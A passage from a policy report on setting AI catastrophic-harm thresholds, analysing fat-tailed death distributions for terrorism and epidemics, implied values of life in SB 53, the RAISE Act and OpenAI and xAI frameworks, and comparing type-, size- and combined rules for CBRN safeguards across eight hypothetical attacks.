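Suppose a developer wants a threshold to cover as many expected deaths as possible. At a tail index of 1.4, among attacks that kill at least 10 people, those that kill at least 50 cause about 53 percent of the deaths, and those that kill at least 1,000 cause about 16 percent. A threshold in the thousands, like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, would therefore leave out most deaths from ordinary terrorism. In Cirillo and Taleb's list, epidemics that killed at least a million people account for more than 98 percent of the deaths, so a threshold at pandemic scale would miss very little.

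These calculations support sorting by size of harm most strongly for contagious agents, and they favour Pannu and colleagues' proposal to start with pandemic agents. For attacks that do not spread, the case for concentrating on the largest is weaker, and the number of attacks matters more. In those cases, help that lets many novices carry out modest attacks could add more deaths than help that makes a few attacks much worse.

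The contrast is another reason to separate contagious from non-contagious agents. It gives less support for dividing non-contagious weapons into many classes by size of harm. The evidence on these weapons comes mostly from bombs and guns, so it would be rash to assume that nerve agents or nuclear weapons follow the same curve.

The tail index describes only how deaths divide among the events that happen, so a low index does not by itself make pandemic attacks the greater danger. The terrorist attacks in the 2007 study killed about 1,000 people a year. Cirillo and Taleb estimated that epidemics above their cut-off of 200,000 deaths kill 20.1 million people on average. If someone caused such an epidemic once in 10,000 years, the expected toll would be about 2,000 deaths a year, twice that of terrorism. At once in 100,000 years it would be about 200, and nobody can measure which rate is closer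 to the truth.

### Doubts about the fitted curves

The tail of any such distribution contains few events, so the estimates are imprecise. Cirillo and Taleb estimate the reciprocal of the tail index at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Two standard errors either side correspond to tail indexes from about 0.4 to 1.7, which is consistent with either answer about which size class matters most. They tested their result by changing each toll at random by up to 20 percent and by removing up to seven epidemics at a time, and the index always stayed below 1. Corral objects that removing more epidemics cannot correct for those already missing, and he found ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths each that are not on the list.

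Corral's main criticism is that a log-normal distribution fits the 72 epidemics at least as well as a power law. He ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on artificial data generated from a log-normal curve, and the results were indistinguishable from those for the real epidemics. The estimated index also rose as he restricted the fit to larger epidemics, from 0.34 for those above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above about 360,000 and more than 1 at the highest cut-offs. A log-normal would produce this rise, but a true power law with an index below 1 generally would not.

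Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. Corral asked how many people an epidemic would kill in total, on average, once it had killed a million. The average for the 18 such epidemics on record is 21 million. A log-normal curve gives 109 million, and a power law with an index below 1 gives no finite average. Corral treated this as a mathematical exercise and stressed that log-normal risks can also be enormous. His criticism therefore weakens the claim that the index is below 1 much more than it weakens the case for worrying about the largest epidemics, which caused most of the recorded deaths whichever curve is used.

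Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, argues that nobody should base risk management on the expected average or a single forecast when the tail is this heavy, unless there is good reason to think a particular case is different. He adds that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail even when its death toll has a very heavy one, so small errors in estimating growth become huge errors in estimating deaths. This is a good argument for precaution, but it makes numerical thresholds harder to set, because a threshold based on expected deaths relies on that same average.

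Corral points out that a cautious planner does not need a fitted curve. Of the 72 epidemics that killed at least 1,000 people, one (1.4 percent) killed about 138 million. He warns that this percentage is unreliable because the records are so incomplete, and it cannot show how likely an even worse epidemic would be.

An unbounded power law also allows death tolls larger than the world's population. With a ceiling of 7.7 billion deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimated an average of 20.1 million for the largest epidemics, compared with 13.9 million in the data. At a tail index of 0.62, however, raising the ceiling tenfold multiplies the average by about 2.4, so much of the estimate comes from tolls larger than the Black Death's, a range with no recorded events. In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extrapolated further, estimating from a few centuries of data that a pandemic killing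 most people would occur more than once in 12,000 years.

### Mixed causes and units of counting

A single curve can also hide a small group of unusual events. Suppose casualties have a tail index of 1.5 in 998 of every 1,000 attacks and 0.5 in the other two, and every attack has at least one casualty. Among attacks with at least 10 casualties, the first group would outnumber the second by about 50 to 1. Among attacks with at least 10,000, the second would outnumber the first by about 20 to 1. A researcher with a few thousand records would see mostly the first group and could badly underestimate the chance of an extreme attack. If some weapons have very different tails from others, it is better to sort attacks by weapon type before fitting curves than to fit one curve to all terrorism.

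The epidemic data mix eras as well as diseases. Corral's count includes 11 epidemics since 2008 but only one, the Black Death, between 750 and 1450. Medicine has also changed, so medieval responses to plague may be a poor guide to a modern outbreak. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics after 1945 because vaccines and treatments had begun to end them. Their index therefore describes epidemics that ran their course without modern treatment, so it is most relevant to a new agent with no vaccine.

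The tail index can even fall on different sides of the dividing line depending on what researchers count as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) found exponents that correspond to a tail index of about 1.5 for individual events within a war, but only 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars. Each tenfold step up in size adds about a third as many deaths as the step before when events are counted individually, but two to three times as many when whole wars are counted. An epidemic resembles a whole war in this respect, since its toll combines thousands of separate infections. If many people used the same AI system to carry out many attacks, an evaluator would have to decide whether to count the attacks separately or together.

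### A past without AI help

All these records come from a time when attackers had little or no help from AI. Clauset and Woodard assumed that the process behind terrorist attacks stayed roughly constant, and admitted that this was unlikely in the long term. Several of the responses published in their journal questioned their assumptions (Paddock, *Editorial*, 2013), including whether attacks are independent and come from the same distribution. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) questions the value of predicting rare events from history alone.

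AI could raise the risk of a catastrophic attack by helping novices carry out more attacks of every size, even if it never made any single attack deadlier. Clauset and Woodard forecast the chance that at least one attack between 2012 and 2021 would be as deadly as the September 11 attack on New York. Their three curves gave 4 to 12 percent with 400 deadly attacks a year, and 19 to 46 percent with 2,000. The tail index was the same in both forecasts, so the increase came from the number of attacks alone. The forecasts are hard to check, because even at 2,000 attacks a year the chance of no such attack was between 54 and 81 percent.

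AI could also change the tail index. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes an explanation that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch proposed for the power law, in which large attacks are exponentially less likely than small ones to get past the planning stage. In a simple version, a plan's potential toll grows at a rate g as the planners keep working, while the authorities stop plans at a rate s. The tail index is then s ÷ g.

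If s is 1.4 and g is 1, the index is 1.4. If an AI system made plans grow deadlier 50% faster, raising g to 1.5, the index would fall to 1.4 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.93, and the largest attacks would begin to dominate expected deaths. Better detection could push the index back up. This model is only one explanation of the pattern. The 2009 paper also describes another, in which terrorist cells merge and break apart.

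## Putting deaths and economic damage on one scale

The fitted curves for attacks and epidemics count deaths or casualties, so they leave out events whose harm is mainly economic. A developer can list mass-disruption events such as dirty bombs as a separate class without comparing them to anything else. But a developer who wants safeguards to scale with harm has to decide how much economic damage is as bad as a given number of deaths.

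### The numbers in current definitions

Most numeric definitions of catastrophic harm give one figure for people and another for money, joined by "or". Dividing the second by the first gives an implied value per life:

implied value per life = dollar threshold ÷ number of people

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at either more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, which implies $20 million per person. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally required 100 people or $1 billion, which implies $10 million per person. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, the amended act lowers the number of people to more than 50 and keeps the $1 billion.

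The AI company xAI has changed its definition twice. In August, xAI (2025) focused on misuse that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and did not mention injuries. By the end of December, xAI (2025) had adopted California's wording. The June version of xAI's framework (2026) contains no figure for harm, though California's legal definition is still in force.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is harder to convert because its figures are ranges. If "thousands" of people starts at 1,000 and "hundreds of billions" of dollars starts at $100 billion, the implied value is $100 million per life. Other readings of the ranges give values from $11 million (9,000 people and $100 billion) to $900 million (1,000 people and $900 billion).

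| Definition | People | Money | Injuries count as deaths? | Implied value per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Yes, if grave | About $100 million at the lower bounds |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | More than 50 | $1 billion in property damage or losses | No | $20 million |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes, if serious | $20 million |
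| New York, RAISE Act, original | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damage | Yes, if serious | $10 million |
| New York, RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes, if serious | $20 million |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 | Over $1 billion in damage | No | $10 million |
| xAI, December 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes, if serious | $20 million |
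| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | No figure | Not stated | None |

The definitions also differ in what they count as damage. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count damage to or loss of property, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts economic damage in general. A contaminated office block could qualify under either definition. A year of cancelled flights and closed restaurants would be economic damage, but it is doubtful that it would count as property damage. The difference matters most for pandemics and evacuations, where much of the cost is lost business.

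In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" harm meant more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which implies $100,000 per life. OpenAI's lower bounds imply a value a thousand times higher, because they equate the same $100 billion with a thousandth as many deaths.

### The official value of a statistical life

Governments already compare money with lives when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives a value of $14.2 million per statistical life for analyses with a 2025 base year.

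This value comes from the amounts people will give up to reduce small risks of death. People already weigh safety when they choose jobs and buy products, as the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) points out. Economists can therefore compare the pay in safer and more dangerous jobs. Suppose that 10,000 workers each accept $1,420 a year less for a job in which the yearly risk of death is lower by 1 in 10,000. On average, one fewer of them dies each year, and together they have given up $14.2 million:

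$1,420 ÷ (1/10,000) = $14.2 million

The life is "statistical" because nobody knows which of the workers would have died. The calculation doesn't show what any of them would pay to avoid certain death, or what their families would accept as compensation for losing them.

The estimate is uncertain. In 2013 the US Department of Transportation set the value at $9.1 million and told analysts to test their conclusions with $5.2 million and $12.9 million as well (*Revised Departmental Guidance 2013*). Scaling that range in proportion to the current value gives about $8 million to $20 million. The $20 million implied by SB 53 is at the top of that range, and the $100 million implied by OpenAI's lower bounds is about seven times the current value.

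At $14.2 million per life, $1 billion of damage equals about 70 deaths, so the two thresholds in SB 53 are fairly close, with the money threshold slightly harder to reach. OpenAI's $100 billion equals about 7,000 deaths, but its threshold for people may begin at 1,000. At that rate, OpenAI requires much more harm from an attack that damages the economy than from one that kills, which makes a dirty bomb less likely to qualify.

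The department also adjusts the official value over time for changes in prices and real incomes. A billion dollars equalled about 110 deaths at the 2012 value. If the value keeps rising at its average rate since 2019, about 4.5 percent a year, it will reach $20 million in about eight years. Unlike a threshold in deaths, a threshold in fixed dollars becomes easier to reach as prices rise.

Injuries complicate the comparison further. California and New York count one seriously injured person the same as one death, while the Department of Transportation assigns lower values to preventing injuries than to preventing a death. If a serious injury counted as a tenth of a death, 50 serious injuries would equal 5 deaths, and treating them as equivalent to $1 billion would imply $200 million per life.

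### Whether "or" sets a price

The implied values above assume that drafters saw the two thresholds as equally bad, but the drafters may have meant only that either one is bad enough to matter. Similarly, a parent might take a child to the doctor for a fever above 39 degrees or a cough that lasts three weeks without thinking the two are equally serious.

The rule in SB 53 behaves like two separate triggers. Let D be the number of people killed or seriously injured and M the damage. An event qualifies if either D ÷ 50 or M ÷ $1 billion is greater than 1. A single scale would add the damage to the deaths, using some value per life, V:

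total harm in deaths = D + M ÷ V

The two rules can give different results. Suppose an attack kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. It reaches neither threshold, so it does not qualify under SB 53. At $14.2 million per life, the damage equals about 63 deaths, for a total of 103. An attack that kills 51 people and destroys no property would qualify, although its total is about half as large.

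The drafting history also suggests that nobody worked from an exchange rate. New York cut the number of people from 100 to 50 but kept the $1 billion, which doubled the implied value of a life. California seems to have done the same. An early California Assembly committee analysis, apparently of the same bill, gives a threshold of more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives more than 50, both alongside $1 billion. xAI also went from 100 to 50 and kept the $1 billion. These changes are not independent, because New York and xAI were moving towards California's definition.

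OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set a threshold of "hundreds of billions of dollars" for economic damage but gave no number for harm to people, referring only to "many individuals". OpenAI later put a number on deaths and kept the dollar figure the same. It says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. That explains why both numbers are large, but not how they relate to each other.

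So the implied values are weak evidence of what drafters think a life is worth. They still describe the effect of the rules, because an event with 51 deaths brings the same legal duties as one with slightly more than $1 billion in damage. This equal treatment is easy to defend when the duties are light. Cooley describes the amended RAISE Act as a law about transparency and reporting, with no detailed restrictions on releasing models. The threshold in such a law only has to identify events large enough to report on.

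Two thresholds are not enough when a company has to rank the risks that exceed either one. The OpenAI governance framework and xAI's June framework both say that the company considers "the scale and probability of harm" when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither explains how to compare economic damage with deaths. A company can avoid the comparison by giving equal attention to every risk above the thresholds, but it then loses the main advantage of sorting by size.

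The harm figures may also have little influence on daily decisions. In xAI's December framework, the criterion for releasing a model was that it answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That criterion would be the same whatever the dollar threshold for harm. The framework also accepted the radiological and nuclear risks partly because nuclear material is strictly controlled. This argument is weaker for dirty bombs, since US agencies disagree about whether current rules protect radioactive sources well enough. Dirty bombs are one of the weapons for which this disagreement matters most if the definition includes $1 billion of damage.

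### Other ways to combine harms

A scale can put deaths and money side by side without converting one into the other in every case. The UK government's National Risk Register scores emergencies from 1 to 5 on several dimensions, including deaths and economic cost, and gives each risk an overall level of impact. The last column of the table divides the lowest cost at each level by the lowest number of deaths at that level.

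| Level | Deaths | Economic cost | Implied value per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds | £1 million |
| 2, limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions | £1.1 million |
| 3, moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions | £2.4 million |
| 4, significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions | £5 million |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions | £10 million |

Costs rise tenfold at each level but deaths rise only about fivefold, so the implied value of a life roughly doubles with each step above level 2. It seems more likely that officials wanted convenient round steps for each dimension than that they valued a life ten times as much in a catastrophe as in a minor accident.

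The scale suits emergencies a national government has to plan for, but its top level is too wide for comparing weapons. An attack that killed 1,100 people and a pandemic that killed millions would both score 5 for deaths. A developer could keep pairing deaths with economic costs and add levels for more than 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million deaths, but would have to choose the cost for each new level.

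Evaluators also have to decide how to combine several scores into one. Suppose a dirty bomb kills 10 people and does $30 billion (about £23 billion) of damage, scoring 2 for deaths and 5 for cost. Averaging the scores gives 3.5, which makes a very bad result on one dimension look moderate because the other is mild. Using the worst score gives 5, which avoids this problem and does not require anyone to combine money and deaths in one sum.

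But the worst-dimension rule ignores how harms add up across dimensions. A risk that scores 4 on every dimension ranks below one that scores 5 on a single dimension and 1 on the rest. The rule also still relies on a conversion between deaths and money, made when somebody decided that tens of billions of pounds belongs at the same level as more than 1,000 deaths. The rule in SB 53 is a worst-dimension rule with only two levels, above and below the threshold.

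Health-adjusted life years deal with injuries better than either method does. The measure adds the years of life that victims lose to the years they spend in poor health, with each year of poor health counted as a fraction of a lost year. In the US planning scenarios, an attack with blister agents kills 150 people and puts 70,000 in hospital, while a nerve-agent attack kills 6,000 and injures 350. Suppose that each death costs 40 healthy years and each injury reduces a person's health by a fifth for one year:

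Blister agents: 150 × 40 + 70,000 × 0.2 = 20,000 healthy years

Nerve agent: 6,000 × 40 + 350 × 0.2 = about 240,000 healthy years

The nerve-agent attack is about 12 times as bad. But if the injuries last for 20 years, each one means 4 lost healthy years, and the blister-agent attack is worse, with 286,000 healthy years lost compared with about 241,000 for the nerve-agent attack. Evaluators therefore need to find out how long the injuries last, which they could not tell from a simple count of casualties or deaths.

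Health-adjusted years don't include economic damage, so comparing the two still requires a dollar value for each year. Dividing $14.2 million by 40 years gives about $355,000 per healthy year. Counting health-adjusted years also gives less weight to the deaths of older people, who have fewer years to lose, and many people consider that unfair.

Evaluators can instead use a different unit for each kind of risk, as Anterola and colleagues do when they count cyberattacks in dollars and biological attacks in casualties. This works when one kind of harm clearly dominates. It is harder to apply to radiological weapons, because a dirty bomb looks minor when measured in deaths and very serious when measured in dollars.

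### Two worked examples

The dirty bomb above, with 10 deaths and $30 billion of damage, shows how much depends on the value of a life. At $13 million, close to the official value for 2023, the damage equals about 2,300 deaths:

10 + $30 billion ÷ $13 million ≈ 2,300

At the current $14.2 million, the total is about 2,100. The range of roughly $8 million to $20 million gives totals from about 3,700 down to 1,500. All of these are in the thousands, so the bomb would arguably count as severe by OpenAI's standard if deaths and economic damage were added together. It does not count as severe under the actual definition, which joins the two triggers with "or", because it reaches neither one.

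The second example is COVID-19. At the same $13 million per life, the 14.9 million deaths that the WHO attributed to the pandemic in 2020 and 2021 come to:

14.9 million × $13 million ≈ $194 trillion

Using the official value for 2020, $11.6 million, lowers the total to about $173 trillion, which is still twice that year's world output of about $85 trillion. The value of a statistical life describes what people would pay to avoid small risks, so this doesn't mean that the world lost more than it produced. The total comes to about $22,000 for every person alive, twice the average output per person, so people could not have paid it.

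The total is therefore useful for ranking harms, but no one could pay it. It also depends on counting lives lost instead of years of healthy life lost. COVID-19 killed mostly older people. If each victim lost ten healthy years on average, the total at $355,000 per year would be about $53 trillion, less than a year of world output.

For many comparisons, it is enough to know the dollar value per life at which two events would be equally bad, without settling on an exact value for a life. To find this value, the next table divides the dirty bomb's $30 billion of damage by the number of deaths in each of the other events. For simplicity, it leaves out the bomb's own 10 deaths and any economic damage from the other events.

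| Event to compare with the dirty bomb | Deaths | Value per life at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve-agent attack on a crowd | 60 | $500 million |
| Larger chemical attack | 1,000 | $30 million |
| US nerve-agent scenario | 6,000 | $5 million |
| COVID-19, 2020 and 2021 | 14.9 million | $2,000 |

The dirty bomb is the worse event if a life is valued below the figure in the last column. It is worse than the attack that kills 60 people under every definition tabulated earlier, including OpenAI's at its lower bounds. It is less bad than the US nerve-agent scenario at any value above $5 million, and nobody is likely to defend a value low enough to make it worse than COVID-19. The choice of value changes the result only for the attack that kills 1,000 people, which is less bad than the bomb at $14.2 million per life but worse at $100 million.

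If a life is worth between $10 million and $100 million, the damage from this bomb equals 300 to 3,000 deaths. A developer can rank it below a pandemic and above a small poisoning without choosing a value within that range. The choice affects the ranking only for attacks that kill several hundred to a few thousand people. Including the economic damage from those attacks would lower each break-even death toll, so the bomb would rank somewhat lower than it does in the table.

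### Objections to a single scale

Rich people can pay more than poor people to avoid a risk, so a value of life based on what people pay depends on their income. The Department of Transportation raises its figure as real incomes rise. If the value were proportional to income, a life in a country with a tenth of US income per person would be worth $1.42 million. The dirty bomb's $30 billion of damage would then equal about 21,000 deaths there, compared with about 2,100 in the United States. A scale that treated damage in Manhattan as worse than 20,000 deaths in a poor country would be hard to defend.

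The choice also changes the COVID-19 example. Average income worldwide is roughly a sixth of the US level, so a value per death scaled in proportion to income would be about $2.4 million. The 14.9 million deaths would then come to about $35 trillion.

Evaluators can use the same dollar value for every life, as the Department of Transportation does within the United States, where it doesn't lower the figure for poorer travellers. Extending that rule to the whole world is a moral choice that wage data can't justify, but it is a reasonable one for a threshold meant to protect people wherever an attack happens. The rule doesn't adjust for economic damage, though, and a billion dollars of damage hurts a poor country far more than a rich one. Measuring damage as a share of the affected country's annual output would help. A $30 billion loss is about a thousandth of US annual output, but it could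 equal a whole year's output for a small economy.

Prices based on ordinary jobs and purchases may also not apply to terrorism. People may fear radiation or infection more than a fall at work and be willing to pay more to avoid them. The break-even table can partly address this doubt. If people would pay three times the official value to avoid death in a chemical attack, or about $43 million, the attack that kills 1,000 people would rank above the dirty bomb, but no other rankings would change.

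The other serious objection is that totals in money leave out the collapse of institutions. Raman and colleagues criticize lists of dangerous AI abilities for leaving out long-term harms such as the decline of democratic norms, and say that nobody has a common scale for deciding which harms are intolerable. Saeri and colleagues tried to include such harms in a scale that treats the worldwide collapse of democracy as catastrophic, on the same level as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They warn that the levels may not match across types of harm, since permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths. They also note that their experts may have concentrated on the harms that were easiest to quantify, such as financial losses.

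A death count misses the collapse of institutions as badly as a monetary total does, so the objection applies to any numeric scale. One remedy is to add a dimension defined in words, such as the failure of essential services across a country, and let it trigger safeguards without assigning it a monetary value. The UK register scores disruption to essential services in this way. Such a description is vaguer than a death count, so two evaluators may disagree about whether services have failed.

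The omission matters less for weapons than for risks such as mass manipulation, because a weapon that destroyed a country's institutions would probably also kill very large numbers of people or do enormous economic damage, and so reach an existing trigger. An exception might be a contagious agent that closed borders for a year but killed few people, since a definition limited to property damage could exclude it.

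## Eight cases sorted both ways

The choice of grouping matters in practice only where it changes what a developer does about a model. To find those places, this section sorts eight attacks under each of three rules. Each case assumes that a developer finds its model gives a small group real help with the attack and must decide whether to strengthen the model's safeguards.

1. **Type rule.** A threshold trips if the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The same safeguards apply to all four.
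2. **Size rule.** A threshold trips if the attack would kill at least 1,000 people or do at least $100 billion of damage, whatever the weapon. These are the lower ends of the ranges in OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm.
3. **Combined rule.** Help with any of the four weapon types trips a threshold, but the safeguards come in three grades. The lower grade is for attacks below the size rule's threshold, the upper grade for attacks above it, and the top grade for pandemic-class events.

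British emergency planners already use something like the combined rule. The risk register of Staffordshire Prepared (2026), a local planning body, lists smaller-, medium- and larger-scale CBRN attacks as three separate risks.

The standard for judging the results is that stronger safeguards are justified if the same help could plausibly lead to harm equivalent to at least 1,000 deaths, with each $14.2 million of damage counted as one death. "Plausibly" means roughly the same as "reasonable worst-case scenario" in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which is the worst believable version of a risk after planners exclude highly unlikely extremes. This standard is based on size, which gives the size rule an advantage, but it covers the harm the help could lead to, while the size rule covers only the attack in question.

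A false alarm occurs when a threshold trips without justification, and a miss occurs when a threshold should trip but does not. Every other result is a match. The harm figures are assumptions chosen to fit the ranges in earlier sections.

| Case | Assumed harm | Type rule | Size rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent in a subway | 60 deaths | Chemical; trips; match | Mass-casualty; does not trip; miss | Chemical, lower grade; trips; match |
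| Cyberattack that releases gas from a chemical plant | 3,000 deaths | Not listed; does not trip; miss | Mass-casualty; trips; match | Not listed; does not trip; miss |
| Dirty bomb | 10 deaths, $30 billion | Radiological; trips; match | Mass-disruption; does not trip; miss | Radiological, lower grade; trips; match |
| Aerosol of a non-contagious pathogen | 5,000 deaths | Biological; trips; match | Mass-casualty; trips; match | Biological, upper grade; trips; match |
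| Contagious engineered pathogen | 10 million deaths | Biological; trips; match | Pandemic-class; trips; match | Biological, top grade; trips; match |
| Livestock disease | No deaths, $5 billion | Biological; trips; false alarm | Mass-disruption; does not trip; match | Biological, lower grade; trips; false alarm |
| Crude nuclear device | 20,000 deaths | Nuclear; trips; match | Mass-casualty; trips; match | Nuclear, upper grade; trips; match |
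| Large conventional bombing | 200 deaths | Not listed; does not trip; match | Mass-casualty; does not trip; match | Not listed; does not trip; match |

Each rule sorts six of the eight cases correctly. The type rule and the combined rule make the same two mistakes because they use the same list of weapons, while the size rule makes two different ones.

### Where the rules disagree

Sorting by type clearly works better in the Tokyo subway case. Sarin killed far more people in Ghouta than in Tokyo because the Ghouta attackers had military weapons and much more of the agent, but the chemistry was the same. A developer that strengthens its safeguards only when it expects 1,000 deaths has to guess where and how someone will use sarin. Under the type rule, the developer needs to know only whether the model helps people make sarin, which testers can study.

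British officials have had similar trouble with small chemical attacks. The UK's 2023 register gave small-scale CBRN attacks an impact score of 2 out of 5, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. Yet the Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* describes toxic releases with "potentially large numbers of casualties and fatalities".

A defender of the size rule could reply that developers should grade the help by the worst attack it could plausibly support. That would fix the subway case. But almost any real help with a nerve agent would then cross the threshold, so for chemical weapons the size rule would work much like the type rule.

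Sorting by size clearly works better in the chemical plant case. The attackers need help with hacking but not with chemistry, because the plant has already made the gas. Helping them would not cross thresholds like OpenAI's, which are based on whether a model helps novices create known chemical threats. Yet the gas could poison and kill thousands of people, as the Bhopal accident showed.

Developers can answer that cyberattacks have their own category, and OpenAI's 2025 framework lists hacking industrial systems among the dangers at its Critical cyber level. That would probably cover the case, but only because the company added a cyber category to its list of weapon types. OpenAI's governance framework could also cover the case under CBRN, which there includes help with the "release" of dangerous materials, though the CBRN tiers measure help with creating threats.

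California's law is harder to apply. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a person directed the hacking, the case would count only as expert-level help with the "creation or release" of a chemical weapon. The law does not define a chemical weapon. Gas that someone releases to kill would qualify under the OPCW's definition, but a court might think of a weapon as something an attacker builds.

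The size rule misses the dirty bomb because the bomb's deaths and damage each fall below their thresholds, although together they are equivalent to about 2,100 deaths. The bomb would trip a size rule that added the two, or one that used the worst score on any dimension, as the UK register does. It trips the type rule without any of this arithmetic, but that rule places it under the same safeguards as a pandemic virus. OpenAI has no threshold for radiological weapons and says in its 2025 framework only that it would heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

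The livestock disease is a biological weapon under the UN's definition, which covers harm to animals, so it triggers the type rule. The assumed $5 billion of damage is equivalent to about 350 deaths, and the safeguards would mostly affect vets and animal researchers. The disease also triggers the combined rule, but at the lower grade, where a developer might add a filter for a narrow set of questions. Not everyone would call this a false alarm. Pannu and colleagues put animal epidemics in their highest class if they are comparable to a human pandemic, although an outbreak that costs $5 billion would probably not qualify.

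### If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten

Official estimates sometimes change greatly. ITPro reports that the UK's 2020 register rated cyberattacks as minor, with damage of only tens of millions of pounds. By 2023, cyberattacks on infrastructure were rated moderate. In the 2026 register, a moderate rating can mean costs of hundreds of millions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Some of that increase may reflect worse attacks or a different scale. In 2026 the government also raised its rating for a water supply failure to catastrophic, after further analysis found much greater effects on essential services.

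Suppose the harms in the table are correct, but the analyst applying the rules estimates them at a tenth or ten times their true size.

No verdict changes under the type rule, because it does not use the estimate.

Four of the eight verdicts can change under the size rule:

- **Estimate too low.** The chemical plant attack appears to kill 300 people and the aerosol 500, so both matches become misses.
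- **Estimate too high.** The dirty bomb appears to do $300 billion of damage, so a miss becomes a match. The conventional bombing appears to kill 2,000 people, so a match becomes a false alarm.

The results for the other four cases stay the same. The nerve agent is still missed at 600 deaths, and the livestock disease does not trip a threshold even at $50 billion. The crude nuclear device trips one at 2,000 deaths, and the contagious pathogen does at 1 million.

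Under the combined rule, an error in the estimate can move a case to another grade, but every threshold that was triggered before still is. If the estimate is too low, the aerosol drops to the lower grade, where the safeguards are too weak for it. The contagious pathogen could also drop a grade, because 1 million deaths is well below COVID-19's toll. A developer could keep the pathogen in the top grade by putting any agent that can keep spreading among people there, which requires no estimate of deaths. If the estimate is too high, the dirty bomb rises to the upper grade, which does little harm because its true damage is equivalent to more than 1,000 deaths.

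Analysts can deal with the uncertainty by rounding up. OpenAI's governance framework describes treating models as having crossed a capability threshold when the company could not rule it out. An analyst who applied the same caution to harm by multiplying every estimate by ten would classify the dirty bomb correctly, but would still miss the nerve agent and would wrongly flag the bombing.

The figures in the table could also be wrong. If the same help could lead to a conventional bombing that killed 2,000 people, and the analyst still expected 200, all three rules would miss it. Clauset and Woodard's 37 percent estimate for explosives suggests that a bombing on that scale is possible. If the livestock disease really cost $50 billion, the damage would be equivalent to about 3,500 deaths. The type rule's false alarm would then become a match, and the size rule would miss the case.

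### Scoring the rules on the four jobs

The scores run from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). They are judgements, and adding them up would assume that all four jobs matter equally.

| Job | Type rule | Size rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Setting thresholds | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sizing safeguards | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Comparing reports | 2 | 1 | 2 |

**Choosing tests.** The type rule scores 3 because a developer can use it to decide which experts to hire. Testers also need to know what people can already find without the model, and that differs by subject. California's law, for example, excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form. Raman and colleagues suggest comparing models with specialist textbooks as well as the web when the concern is a skilled attacker.

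The size rule scores 1 because five of the eight cases fall into its mass-casualty class, and each of those five needs a different specialist. The combined rule scores 3 because it leads to the same tests as the type rule, and the grades help a developer decide which to run first.

**Setting thresholds.** The type rule scores 1 even though it gets six cases right, because a yes-or-no verdict hides how much help it takes to trip a threshold. Raman and colleagues propose a single figure for all four weapon types. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it raised an attacker's chance of success by 25 percentage points at any relevant stage. Suppose that the whole attack became 25 points more likely to succeed:

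Nerve agent: 0.25 × 60 = 15 extra expected deaths per attempt

Contagious pathogen: 0.25 × 10 million = 2.5 million extra expected deaths per attempt

Raman and colleagues set cautious thresholds to leave a margin for error. Even so, a threshold low enough for the pathogen would be far too strict for the nerve agent.

The size rule scores 2. It lets a developer accept less uplift where the harm is greater, but half its verdicts depend on an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A developer also can't make the threshold fully proportional to harm. Limiting the pathogen to 15 extra expected deaths per attempt would require detecting an increase of 1.5 in a million in the chance of success, which no trial with human participants could do.

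Changing the size threshold doesn't solve the problem either. All eight cases exceed California's threshold of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in property damage, as long as enough of the livestock losses count as property. A size rule with that threshold would correct the errors on the nerve agent and the dirty bomb but wrongly flag the livestock disease and the bombing, so it would still get six of the eight right.

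The combined rule also scores 2. Developers could set a lower limit on uplift for the top grade than for the others, but the chemical plant attack would still be missing from the list. They could add cyberattacks on infrastructure and conventional attacks as named types, as Staffordshire Prepared does, though the longer list would still leave out any danger nobody had thought of.

**Sizing safeguards.** The type rule scores 1 because it requires the same protection for the livestock disease as for the pandemic pathogen.

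The size rule scores 2. It makes safeguards stricter for worse attacks, but engineers can't tell from "mass-casualty" whether to filter chemistry or microbiology. It also ignores likelihood. BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) notes that the UK's 2025 register classed both pandemics and large-scale CBRN attacks as catastrophic but rated a pandemic more likely. The combined rule ignores likelihood too, but scores 3 because it uses the type to decide which questions to filter and the grade to decide how strictly.

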